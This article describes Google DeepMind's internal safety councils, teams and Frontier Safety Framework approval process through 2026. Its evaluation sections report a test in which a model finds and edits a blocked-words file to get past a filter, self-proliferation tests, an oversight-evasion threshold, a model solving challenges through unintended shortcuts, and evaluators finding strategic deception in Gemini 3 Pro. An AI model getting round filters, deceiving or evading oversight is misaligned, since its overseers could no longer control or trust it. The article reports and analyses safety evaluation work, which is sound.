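# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety and Governance group and the company's internal safety review

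## The two councils that review Google DeepMind's work

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory and develops its Gemini models. Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, with its Google Brain research group. Two councils inside the laboratory review its work. The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) reviews research and projects for all kinds of ethical and safety problems, and the AGI Safety Council considers extreme risks from more powerful systems. Three teams work alongside them: Allan Dafoe's Frontier Safety and Governance group, which works on severe risks and AI policy; Anca Dragan's AI Safety and Alignment team, which does technical research; and Helen King's responsibility team of roughly 90 people. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google was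 moving the responsibility team out of the laboratory in early September 2026.

Google DeepMind's councils and teams have similar names and are easy to confuse. A council is a committee of people who mostly have other jobs. They meet at intervals, consider work that colleagues bring to them, and give advice or a recommendation. A team does the work itself, such as running tests, writing risk assessments or training models. For example, when Google DeepMind advertised in 2025 for research scientists and engineers to join its AGI Safety & Alignment Team, it was hiring people to develop technical defences against severe harm, not to review other people's projects.

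Three terms recur in the company's descriptions of both councils. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Google's AI Principles are the company's published charter for how it develops and uses AI, and the RSC reviews projects against them.

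### The Responsibility and Safety Council

The RSC goes back to 2018, the year Lila Ibrahim became DeepMind's first chief operating officer (TNW, 2023). In *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly*, Ibrahim (2022) wrote that one of her first initiatives was to formalise a multidisciplinary leadership group that advised on the risks and social impact of the company's research. She waited until the group had met several times before giving it a name or a specific objective, because she wanted members to talk candidly first about what responsibility meant to them. In October 2023, Google DeepMind wrote in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that the RSC had held regular review meetings for "more than five years", which puts the first of them in 2018 at the latest.

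The RSC was almost certainly once called the Institutional Review Committee. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, September 2022) used that name for DeepMind's review body, which met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, and security and policy specialists. The committee's subject matter was nearly identical to the RSC's, and in 2023 the company said the RSC had existed for five years, which covers the period when the committee was meeting.

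Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also gave an unusually full account of how DeepMind decided how much to release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Staff consulted more than 30 outside specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. The specialists thought that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, and many argued for free and wide access. They also persuaded DeepMind not to withhold the system's low-confidence predictions, as it had been considering. The committee then "endorsed" a set of releases, including open source code and a free public database. This was a fairly easy case because the outside advice favoured release, and a harder one would be better evidence of the committee's influence. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that reviewers also regularly suggested changing or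 slowing research or applications, but they gave no example.

The October 2023 submission is the best public description of the procedure. The British government had asked the company to set out its safety practices before the AI Safety Summit it was about to host. Google DeepMind described a sequence that begins well before the council meets:

1. The Responsible Development and Innovation team, known as ReDI, works with researchers to find out whether a model they want to build or update poses ethical or safety risks.
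2. If it may, ReDI and the developers carry out a standardised Ethics and Safety Assessment, which covers the model's risks, its benefits and the planned safeguards. They update it as development goes on.
3. Leading models also go through a suite of evaluations. In 2023 the tests for language models already in use covered content safety and fairness, while tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, were still in development.
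4. The RSC draws on the assessment and the test results. It recommends whether development or deployment should proceed, and on what conditions.

According to the submission, the council's members were a rotating set of the laboratory's senior leaders, chosen to represent different teams and functions. That is a narrower pool than the mixed panel of specialists in the 2022 account, though both descriptions could fit the same people. The RSC is separate from the Responsible AI Council, a body of senior executives that, according to the same submission, Google had set up to assess novel and high-risk issues in developing and deploying models.

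Staff do most of the reviewing. The duties in Google DeepMind's July 2024 job advertisement for an *AI Ethics & Safety Manager* included leading ethics and safety reviews, helping to manage the RSC and presenting projects to it. A June 2026 advertisement for an *Emerging Impacts Manager* lists much the same duties, so the council was still receiving project assessments that summer. Council members therefore see a project largely through an assessment prepared by staff, and the quality of their judgement depends a good deal on those staff.

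The councils can request work as well as judge it, which gives them modest influence over what the company measures. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), with Dafoe as one of two senior authors, wrote in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* that part of the role of both councils was to "steer and request work in safety-critical areas". For example, reviews of early models that handle both images and text revealed a lack of good ways to measure discriminatory bias across those formats, and researchers then developed new tests for it. Before the first Gemini release, RSC members also met to learn how to read the results of "assurance evaluations", tests that use prompts the development team has not seen.

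What the council measures projects against has changed. The AI Principles that Google first published in 2018, and reprinted in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), had seven objectives, among them social benefit, avoiding unfair bias and accountability to people. They also listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
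- weapons;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

By May 2025 Google had replaced that text. Google's *AI Principles* now has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and no list of excluded applications. It commits Google to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh their foreseeable risks, and to human oversight in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The RSC's stated task is still to evaluate work against the AI Principles, but the new text changes what that involves. In 2023 a reviewer could have turned down a weapons project by citing a line in the charter, whereas a reviewer using the newer text has to argue that the risks are too great or that the project breaches those wider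 principles.

Recent descriptions of the council also differ. In April 2025, Dragan and colleagues described it as an internal review group that evaluates work against the AI Principles and advises research and product teams. Its co-chairs were Ibrahim and Helen King, then Senior Director of Responsibility. In December 2025, Isaac and Larter described a more active role in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*. They wrote that the council watches for new risks, examines the assessments that staff prepare, and works with other teams to "implement" technical and policy safeguards. They did not mention the AI Principles. By March 2026, Google DeepMind's standing web page, *Responsibility & Safety*, used almost the same wording as the April description, but gave King's title as Vice President, Responsibility.

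The word "implement" is odd in this series because, in the 2023 procedure, the teams developing a model put the safeguards in place while the RSC advised. It is more likely loose drafting than a sign that the council had taken over that work, since Isaac and Larter were announcing a research partnership and gave the council a single sentence, and the company's own page still used the advisory wording three months later. The company's descriptions of the council's role in launches are similarly loose. *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on an image generator, describes the RSC as reviewing models "to make release decisions", while *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says the council "informs" them.

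### The AGI Safety Council

The second council is younger and less well documented. Google DeepMind did not name it in the October 2023 submission, although that document covers the risks of future models at length. In April 2024, Weidinger and colleagues named the council, described it as focusing "on safety for extreme risks" and cited a company web page that they dated to 2023. The council probably became public in late 2023 or early 2024, but no founding announcement gives a more exact date.

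The 2023 submission did describe a committee with some similar duties. Under a scheme that the company was then exploring, staff would assign each frontier model a risk category before training, based on how well they expected it to perform, and would check during training that its performance was not far above the forecast. The category would determine the safeguards. Developers who wanted to relax them could take the model to an "expert committee", which would examine the evidence and could change the category. The safeguards would have stayed in place unless the committee agreed to relax them, which would have given it real power. Google DeepMind has not said that the AGI Safety Council took on this role, and its later descriptions of the council include no similar role.

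In spring 2024, Google DeepMind advertised for an AGI Safety Manager, the "first operational hire" to support the council, with applications due by 6 May. The successful candidate would "help define the role and the mode of operation of the committee", which suggests that the council existed before anyone had settled how it should work. The advertisement put three kinds of extreme risk within the council's scope: misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend; misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to do harm; and structural risks, which arise from the way many people, organisations and systems interact, without any one of them being clearly at fault.

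The manager would write analyses and reports for the council, lead AGI safety reviews of "relevant projects" and pass guidance between the council and project teams. The job involved close work with Dafoe's group and with the teams for alignment research and Gemini safety. AGI by the company's own definition did not yet exist, but the link to the Gemini safety team suggests that the council also dealt with current products. The advertisement did not explain what made a project relevant, or whether every new Gemini model counted.

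Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, leads the council. He was one of the four authors of the April 2025 post, so its description of the council's powers is about as authoritative as a public one can be. According to Dragan and colleagues, the council analyses AGI risk and best practices, "making recommendations on safety measures". This is weaker than a power of approval, because someone else makes the decision and may reject the council's recommendation. Dragan and colleagues did not say who makes that decision.

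On its March 2026 web page, Google DeepMind wrote that the council works with the RSC to safeguard the company's "processes, systems and research" against extreme risks from powerful future AGI systems. The page doesn't mention recommendations. "Safeguard" describes the council's aim but not its means, so the word doesn't show that the council gained a new power, even though it sounds stronger than "recommend".

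### Where the two councils meet

Google DeepMind usually says that Legg's AGI Safety Council "works closely with" the RSC. In the April 2025 version, they do so to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, which suggests that the two councils carry out that review together. In the March 2026 version, the RSC alone does the evaluation and the AGI Safety Council handles extreme risks. Under the later version, the councils divide the work by type of harm, with the RSC considering a project as a whole, from bias to physical danger, and the AGI Safety Council considering the small set of outcomes that would be catastrophic.

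The clearest practical connection between the councils is that the 2024 post supporting the AGI Safety Council and the post helping to manage the RSC were both in ReDI. One manager led AGI safety reviews and the other led ethics and safety reviews, so the same project could plausibly have gone through both, with colleagues from one team preparing the papers. That would make it easy to share information, but it would also make the councils less independent of each other than their separate names imply, because if ReDI left out a piece of evidence, both could miss it.

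Neither council has published rules for handling disagreements. The company has named the RSC's two co-chairs and the AGI Safety Council's leader, but has not published a full list of members for either council. In 2023, it described the RSC's members as its own senior leaders. It has not published minutes, said whether members vote, or disclosed how many cases the councils review, though Google has reported that company-wide reviews under its AI Principles more than doubled in 2023 to over 500.

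The largest gap in what the company has disclosed concerns the power to block a model. In 2023 the RSC could recommend that a model not proceed, and such advice from a committee co-chaired by the chief operating officer would be awkward to ignore. But the company has not said who can overrule the committee or whether a developer can appeal. It has not even said who receives the AGI Safety Council's recommendations.

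## What Dafoe's group does and how it shares work with the alignment team

The RSC judges a model partly on the results of tests that other people run. For severe risks, the main tests are dangerous capability evaluations, which were still in development in 2023. Dafoe's Frontier Safety and Governance group and the AGI Safety and Alignment team, which Rohin Shah leads inside Dragan's organisation, have both described these evaluations as their own work.

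### From long-term strategy to frontier safety

Dafoe is a political scientist who taught at Yale and Oxford and founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at Oxford. While running it, he informally advised Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and Shane Legg. He left GovAI for DeepMind in about 2021. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* (2025), he explained that an adviser inside the company better understands the decisions its executives face and can reach more of them.

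Dafoe's first team at DeepMind was called Long-term Strategy and Governance. Two undated biographies, both titled *Allan Dafoe*, give that name. One is from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and the other is from IGCC, a University of California institute on global conflict. By 16 July 2024, the biography on Dafoe's own website gave his title as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, so the group took its newer name between 2021 and that summer.

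GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page still listed his 2024 title in May 2026, as did the Oxford Martin School's page of the same name that August. Neither page is good evidence of his current title, because outside institutions often leave an affiliate's biography unchanged for years.

### The three parts of the group

Dafoe told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his group had three parts, which he called frontier safety, frontier governance and frontier planning. The episode came out on 14 February 2025, but he was speaking in autumn 2024, as his references to that year's Nobel Prizes and to meetings still to come in November show.

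Staff in the frontier safety part test models for dangerous capabilities, forecast when new ones will arrive and work on ways to reduce the risks. Dafoe's main example was a 2024 paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which reported tests of Gemini 1.0 in four areas:

- persuasion and deception;
- cybersecurity;
- self-proliferation, meaning the tasks a model would need to do to start new copies of itself;
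- self-reasoning, meaning how well a model understands its own situation and can change it to reach a goal.

In one self-reasoning test, the researchers asked the model to write something like an email, but a filter blanked out some of the words it had to include. A file in a mock directory listed the blocked words. To succeed, the model had to detect that it was failing, find the file and remove the words from the list. Another test measured whether the model could identify gaps in its knowledge. It had to answer questions about two historical events with only one web search. One event had happened after its training data ended, so the best use of the search was to look that one up.

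Gemini scored 3 out of 5 for persuasion, 2 for self-proliferation, and between 1 and 2 for cybersecurity and self-reasoning. Dafoe called the five-point scale "very subjective", although the results behind it were more quantitative. The team also hired forecasters with good track records, through the Swift Centre, to predict when future models would reach particular scores.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers have found the most that a model can do. Dafoe pointed to work by Project Zero, a Google security group, which found that language models did much better on cybersecurity tasks when researchers gave them tools and room to reason. A tester who leaves those out could mistake a capable model for a safe one. Dafoe therefore also wanted to study models after release, for instance by watching whether cybersecurity companies use a model and how much it helps them. That evidence is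 more realistic, but it may arrive months after the model gained the ability.

The frontier governance part advises on norms, policies, regulations and institutions, especially where they affect safety. Dafoe said his team was directly involved in setting up a fund for safety research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models. He called the fund the Frontier Safety Fund, apparently meaning the forum's AI Safety Fund. He also said Google DeepMind was in "extensive dialogue" with the British and American AI safety institutes. He thought companies should converge on a shared safety standard, and that keeping separate standards would benefit neither them nor society.

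Frontier planning is the hardest of the three parts to see from outside. Its staff try to anticipate what more powerful AI will bring, and they advise Google DeepMind, Google and society at large. Dafoe named no paper or project when he introduced it, so much of its output may be internal advice.

Dafoe's earlier research suggests why a company might want such work alongside its model tests. In 2019 he and Remco Zwetsloot published a paper on structural risks, one of the three kinds of extreme risk within the AGI Safety Council's scope. One of his examples is the railway, which, according to some historians, gave an advantage to whichever country mobilised its army first and made mobilisation hard to reverse. Inspecting a train would not have revealed these effects, and testing a single AI model has the same limitation. The company has another outlet for this kind of thinking in the DeepMind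 Institute, which it set up to publish essays about AGI. By September 2026 the institute had covered subjects such as economic policy.

Dafoe described his team as "quite small" but gave no headcount. The team was recruiting specialists in international and domestic politics, the governance of technology, and forecasting. He classed these jobs, along with openings in ethics, responsibility and policy, as the "non-technical side". He described technical safety as a separate area with its own large portfolio. A small group hiring mainly social scientists would have needed a lot of help to build and run technical tests. Dafoe said it worked closely with the alignment and Gemini safety teams, among others.

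### Dragan's organisation and Shah's team

By August 2024 Dragan led an organisation with three main parts, which Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described as follows:

- the AGI Safety and Alignment team, the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk;
- Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for the current Gemini models;
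- Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on techniques for reflecting a range of values and viewpoints.

The first of these consisted of AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment did longer-term research, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (helping people supervise systems that may know more than they do). Frontier Safety's duties included working on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's protocol for severe risks, and "developing and running dangerous capability evaluations".

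In summer 2024, the AGI Safety and Alignment team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. In an account first posted on 20 August 2024, Shah and colleagues named Dragan, Shah, Dafoe and Dave Orr as the team's leaders. Legg, who also leads the AGI Safety Council, was its executive sponsor.

Two years later the team was doing more work on Google's products. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that the team had previously avoided working on Gemini's day-to-day priorities because current models seemed a poor guide to future risks. They had since decided that today's models probably resemble the systems that could greatly speed up AI research, so progress in aligning today's models might carry over to those systems. Deep Alignment, a newer subteam, works with the Gemini teams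 to get its methods into production. Interpretability researchers helped build probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity, for Google's defences against misuse. Other members worked with Google's security staff to monitor AI agents that the company uses internally.

Dragan's own job had also moved closer to the product. In an interview on 4 December 2025, Shah told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that Dragan was his manager and that she had started as head of safety but was now co-lead of Gemini post-training. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable assistant and includes much of the training that shapes its behaviour.

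Google DeepMind job advertisements from 2026 suggest that this link went beyond Dragan. One, *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, was for a manager in a "Post-Training & Alignment" programme team who would coordinate both Gemini's safety work and AGI safety research. Another, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training*, was for a Gemini Safety researcher who would work closely with the AGI safety team and the post-training organisation.

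### Who ran the dangerous capability tests

The 2024 accounts of who worked on frontier safety overlap almost completely. In July, Dafoe wrote that he oversaw work on dangerous capability evaluations, risk assessment and "mitigation protocols". In August, Shah and colleagues described the same evaluations as their technical team's work. That autumn, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that frontier safety was part of his group. Shah and colleagues also called the evaluations paper "our paper" and said their small team had led Google's strategy on the Frontier Safety Framework, while Dafoe said the framework had come out of his group's frontier safety work.

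Dafoe's group and Shah's team appear to have been separate units rather than one unit with two names, since most of their other work was different. Shah's team studied interpretability and oversight, which Dafoe did not claim as his group's work, and he described the alignment teams as partners. Google DeepMind also treated the groups as separate in spring 2024, when it advertised for an AGI Safety Manager who would work with both. In a recruitment notice in early 2025, Shah compared Google's spending on technical AGI safety with an outside funder's and left out the company's AI governance teams, giving Dafoe's as an example. But the same notice still named Dafoe as one of the technical team's four leaders.

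Another reading is that Dafoe's group handled policy while Shah's team did the testing. The people Dafoe was hiring fit this reading, but his own biography contradicts it.

Shared leadership fits the evidence best. In 2024 there was probably one Frontier Safety team, made up mostly of technical staff in Dragan's organisation. Dafoe helped to direct it and separately ran a smaller governance and planning staff. This would explain why he could say he oversaw the evaluations while Shah counted the people running them as his own team. It doesn't establish whether Dafoe or Shah set the testers' priorities, or which of them made the final decision on a disputed result.

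Author lists provide little evidence of who managed the tests. Dragan, Helen King and Dafoe signed the May 2024 announcement of the Frontier Safety Framework, which would make sense under any of these arrangements. Dragan, Shah, Four Flynn and Legg signed the April 2025 post on the company's approach to AGI safety. Dafoe's absence could mean that he had less to do with technical work by then, but it is very weak evidence of a change in who managed the tests, because the post was mainly technical and company blog posts usually name only a few people chosen to present the work.

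### Where the testing sits in 2026

The descriptions from 2026 place the testing more clearly in the technical organisation. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, described the AGI Safety and Alignment team as "led by Rohin Shah" and did not mention the four-person leadership. They also listed the first suite of dangerous capability evaluations among the team's achievements, as an example of a "technical enabler" for governance. By this they meant work that rule-makers can use, such as a measurement that works across companies and is hard to game. On this account, the technical team supplies evidence that others use to make policy.

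That would leave Dafoe's group closer to a policy role than it was in 2024, though this conclusion is tentative. Neither of the team's July 2026 posts mentions Dafoe, but both were about technical work, and one was meant to recruit researchers. He could still help decide which risks the team tests for.

Shah and Farquhar wrote that much of the Frontier Safety work had been inside their team when the first framework appeared, but that it had since spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". For example, partner teams produced research on harmful manipulation and cyberattacks that contributed to the risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside guide to the company's safety research, divides the core work among a risk assessment group, a mitigations group and a loss of control group.

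According to Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, the Risk Assessment team is part of Frontier Safety within Shah's team. It measures what frontier models can do and how they tend to behave, and checks whether the planned safeguards are adequate. The risks it covers include loss of control, automated AI research, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company was hiring two engineers to look for new kinds of risk and improve the existing tests.

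*Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* (2026), which Google DeepMind posted on 18 June, places the mitigation team elsewhere, within Gemini Safety. The team's engineers build classifiers that detect misuse, look for coordinated attacks spread over many user sessions, and develop systems that issue strikes against repeat offenders' accounts. This placement fits Shah and Farquhar's statement that their own team contributed "less centrally" to mitigations than to risk assessment.

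This division gives the staff who judge the safeguards some distance from the staff who build them. They are less independent of the people who train Gemini. Shah takes concerns about a model to Dragan, and if she agrees, she raises them one level higher. Shah regards her post-training role as an advantage because it gives her "a significant amount of influence and power". She is in a good position to get a problem fixed, but she also shares responsibility for the model his team is assessing, so she may feel pressure to release it on time. A separate route to senior management through Dafoe would reduce that risk, but neither he nor Shah has described one.

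The management above Dragan has changed since Shah gave that account. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu was to take charge of the laboratory in August 2026 and report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

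## Who approves a frontier model, 2024 to April 2026

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024 and revised three times by April 2026, sets out what should happen when a model comes close to a dangerous ability. Only the second version, from February 2025, names bodies that approve the company's response. A year later, in a separate report, Google named a forum that approves model releases, but it did not explain how the forum relates to the framework or to the two councils.

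### From a test result to a release decision

The framework depends on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. For example, a model reaches the current cyber CCL if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

The process leading to a release has five main steps:

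1. Staff run early warning evaluations, which test for specific dangerous abilities, with tools and other aids available to the model.
2. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which they set somewhat below the CCL. Crossing it means that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests.
3. If a model crosses the alert threshold, specialists judge how close it is to the CCL, and the company draws up a response plan. Most plans consist of safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
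4. If the model has reached the CCL, staff also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.
5. The company decides whether to release the model.

A model that stays below every CCL doesn't need a safety case, so the specialists who decide whether it has reached a CCL have a lot of influence, even if they have no formal say over the release.

### Who decides in each version

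In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that "we will formulate a response plan" but did not say who would approve it. The company was still "exploring" policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model crossed a threshold. It hoped to put the framework into practice by early 2025, which may explain the missing detail.

Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 4 February 2025, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan when a model crosses an alert threshold. The company gave as examples the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It also assigned the AGI Safety Council to periodically review how the framework was working in practice.

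This is a stronger role than the company's other descriptions of the AGI Safety Council suggest. Two months later, Dragan and colleagues wrote only that the council recommends safety measures. Both accounts could be true if the council approved response plans and gave advice on everything else. But version 2.0 is worded loosely enough that one of the three councils, or another body, could have approved a plan alone.

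Approving a response plan also differs from approving a release, though the two could overlap. Under version 2.0, a plan "may involve" pausing deployment or further development until safeguards were ready. Under the firmer first version, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take other steps to keep models from reaching a CCL without adequate protection. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a pause as part of the response plan.

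Version 2.0 required a second approval for models that had reached a CCL. The "appropriate corporate governance body", which Google DeepMind did not name, had to find the safety case adequate before the company made the model generally available. The rule covered only public releases without significant restrictions, so a limited trial could go ahead without this approval.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 22 September 2025, no longer names the councils. It has no governance section and names no approver for response plans. It keeps the review of safety cases, which it assigns to an "appropriate governance function", and extends that review to every external deployment of a model that has reached a CCL. For models that can greatly speed up or automate AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside Google. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies"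 review changes to the framework.

The company therefore required approval in more situations but said less about who would give it. In the blog post announcing version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened its CCL definitions to identify the threats that warrant "the most rigorous governance".

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, has a governance section again, but only three sentences long. It mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" and describes responsibilities as clearly defined, without listing them. A new glossary defines more than a dozen terms, but not "governance function".

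The biggest change in version 3.1 is the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold for harm that would be significant but not severe. One TCL covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and the other covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. Before the company releases a model that has reached a TCL or a CCL, the governance function must accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The same rule applies to high-risk internal uses of models that have reached one of the levels for AI research or misalignment. For a small release to trusted testers, the governance function can accept the risk without a full capability assessment.

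Version 3.1 also allows a response plan to include a new alert threshold, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. A new threshold is reasonable when a test has become too easy to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. But the plan has no named approver, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff who run the tests can also change the threshold.

None of this proves that the two councils lost their role. Google DeepMind's website still described both in March 2026. A general term such as "governance function" lets a company reorganise without rewriting its framework, but it also leaves outsiders unable to check whether a particular body did its job.

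Versions 3.0 and 3.1 also refer to "Google" and not "Google DeepMind", but this is only weak evidence that control had moved to the parent company, because the earlier versions rarely used the laboratory's name either. Version 1.0 uses it once in the main text, in a passage about existing tests, and version 2.0 uses it only in the names of the councils.

### The Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council

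Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) contains the clearest public statement about releases. New models go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". Applications built on those models go through separate expert risk reviews and launch forums, so a new Gemini model and a browser feature that uses it would need separate reviews.

Google did not say who sits on the Launch Review forum, who chairs it or what evidence its members see. It also did not say whether an objection from safety staff is enough to stop a launch. The forum is part of Google DeepMind, so the laboratory appears to approve its own models, but someone higher up at Google may also have to agree.

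The report does not mention the RSC or the AGI Safety Council, even in its passage on governance forums. The forum may have taken over some of their work, but more likely the councils advise and the forum decides. That would fit the *Gemini 2.5* report, in which the RSC "informs" release decisions.

The Launch Review forum is also the best candidate for the framework's unnamed governance function, since both must approve a model before release. Google has not confirmed this, and the function could instead be a council or senior manager whose decision goes to the forum.

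The same report describes the AGI Futures Council, which is separate from Shane Legg's AGI Safety Council. Its members are senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They advise Alphabet's board and Google's management on the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI. These include technical safety and security, international standards, large scientific projects and how to spread the benefits of AGI widely. The council has no stated role in approving models, but it gives directors a regular occasion to discuss long-term safety.

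### How the process worked for Gemini 3.1 Pro

In February 2026, when version 3.0 of the framework was in force, Google DeepMind published a model card (a short summary of a model and its test results) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the CCL. For more detail, it refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the previous model.

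The card does not identify who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company's job advertisements suggest that the Risk Assessment team within Rohin Shah's organisation did. The earlier report explains how the cyber tests worked. Google DeepMind and an outside partner had developed 50 hacking challenges, 12 of them hard. The model could run commands, write programs and search the web. Testers counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

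Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it over the alert threshold. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but the company's experts counted both because they thought the model could probably have solved them properly. The model then failed all 13 challenges in a newer set, which simulated complete multi-stage attacks. The company took this as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

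Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, but the card gives no scores for them. This omission is important because Gemini 3 Pro had almost completed the hard challenges in the first set, so the newer set would be a better measure of progress. Readers can't tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro solved any of the newer challenges. The card does report that Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, performed considerably worse than the standard mode once testers accounted for its running costs.

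For Gemini 3 Pro, "cybersecurity experts" then reviewed the results and determined whether the model had reached the CCL. The report does not identify these experts or say whether they were independent of the testers. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro uses only "we", though the company probably followed the same procedure.

Outside organisations also tested Gemini 3 Pro, but Google DeepMind's staff decided what the findings meant. For example, the outside evaluators found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. The company's specialists concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at stealth or understanding its own situation.

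That second weakness was less clear in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind still placed it below the alert threshold for misalignment because its results on other challenges were inconsistent and its stealth had not improved much. The earlier finding about deception is not revisited in the card.

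Because the model had crossed the cyber alert threshold, the framework called for a response plan. The card reports only that the company continues to use safeguards in this area, and mentions no plan or approver. The omission is more striking for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model to cross the threshold, because version 2.0 of the framework still applied then, and under it the AGI Safety Council, the RSC or a similar body was supposed to approve the plan. The November 2025 report records the crossing but no approval.

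Under version 3.0 of the framework, Google treats the severe risk from a model below every CCL as acceptable. The experts judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below every CCL, so it did not need a safety case and the governance function had none to assess.

The people who set the thresholds also affect which models need a response. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Later analysis found that it had not. Under version 3.0 of the framework, Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another. Google DeepMind said the new framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, because multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to whether someone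 could carry out an attack, but Gemini 3 Pro fell below the threshold at least partly because the company had changed its standard.

The report on Gemini 3 Pro attributes final approval only to "Google's internal decision making processes". The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not mention approval. According to the progress report Google published the same month, the Launch Review forum would have been responsible for approving the release.

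Google DeepMind has published less about its frontier safety assessments of later models. After version 3.1 came out, its frontier safety page listed a full safety report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro. The company still issued model cards, and its *Model cards* page lists one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. These cards can be hard to use because they often refer readers to earlier ones. For instance, the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card mentions recently strengthened frontier safety measures but refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its approach to content safety tests.

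### A GovAI researcher's criticism

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is a review by a member of GovAI, the research institute that Allan Dafoe founded, writing in a personal capacity. The reviewer thought the new version was a meaningful improvement. TCLs prompt the company to act before a risk becomes severe, and a higher security standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The reviewer also found the risk management process easier to follow, and tentatively welcomed Google DeepMind's decision not to write a separate framework for regulators, which Anthropic and OpenAI had done.

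The reviewer was less impressed by the governance section. It does not identify who makes each decision or "who can block a deployment", and it does not explain how staff would escalate a concern or settle a dispute between teams. The reviewer also criticised the framework for not specifying when outside experts would take part or what information they would receive. Anthropic, by comparison, had said it would seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

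The criticism of the governance section is fair. Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a TCL or CCL can't be released until the governance function accepts the risk, so that function can block some releases. But readers need to know who holds this power to judge whether they are likely to use it. Google's progress report offers a partial answer that the reviewer did not discuss. It mentions a forum that approves releases, which can presumably also refuse them.

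Neither public document explains how Google would settle the disagreement if Shah's team thought a model had reached a CCL and the managers responsible for launching it did not. Version 2.0 had at least named some of the bodies that might be involved.

### Who reviews what

The table gives a public source for each duty. Version 2.0 is the only source for named councils approving response plans. Google has since replaced that version, so the councils may no longer have this role.

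| Who | What they review | Their stated power | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
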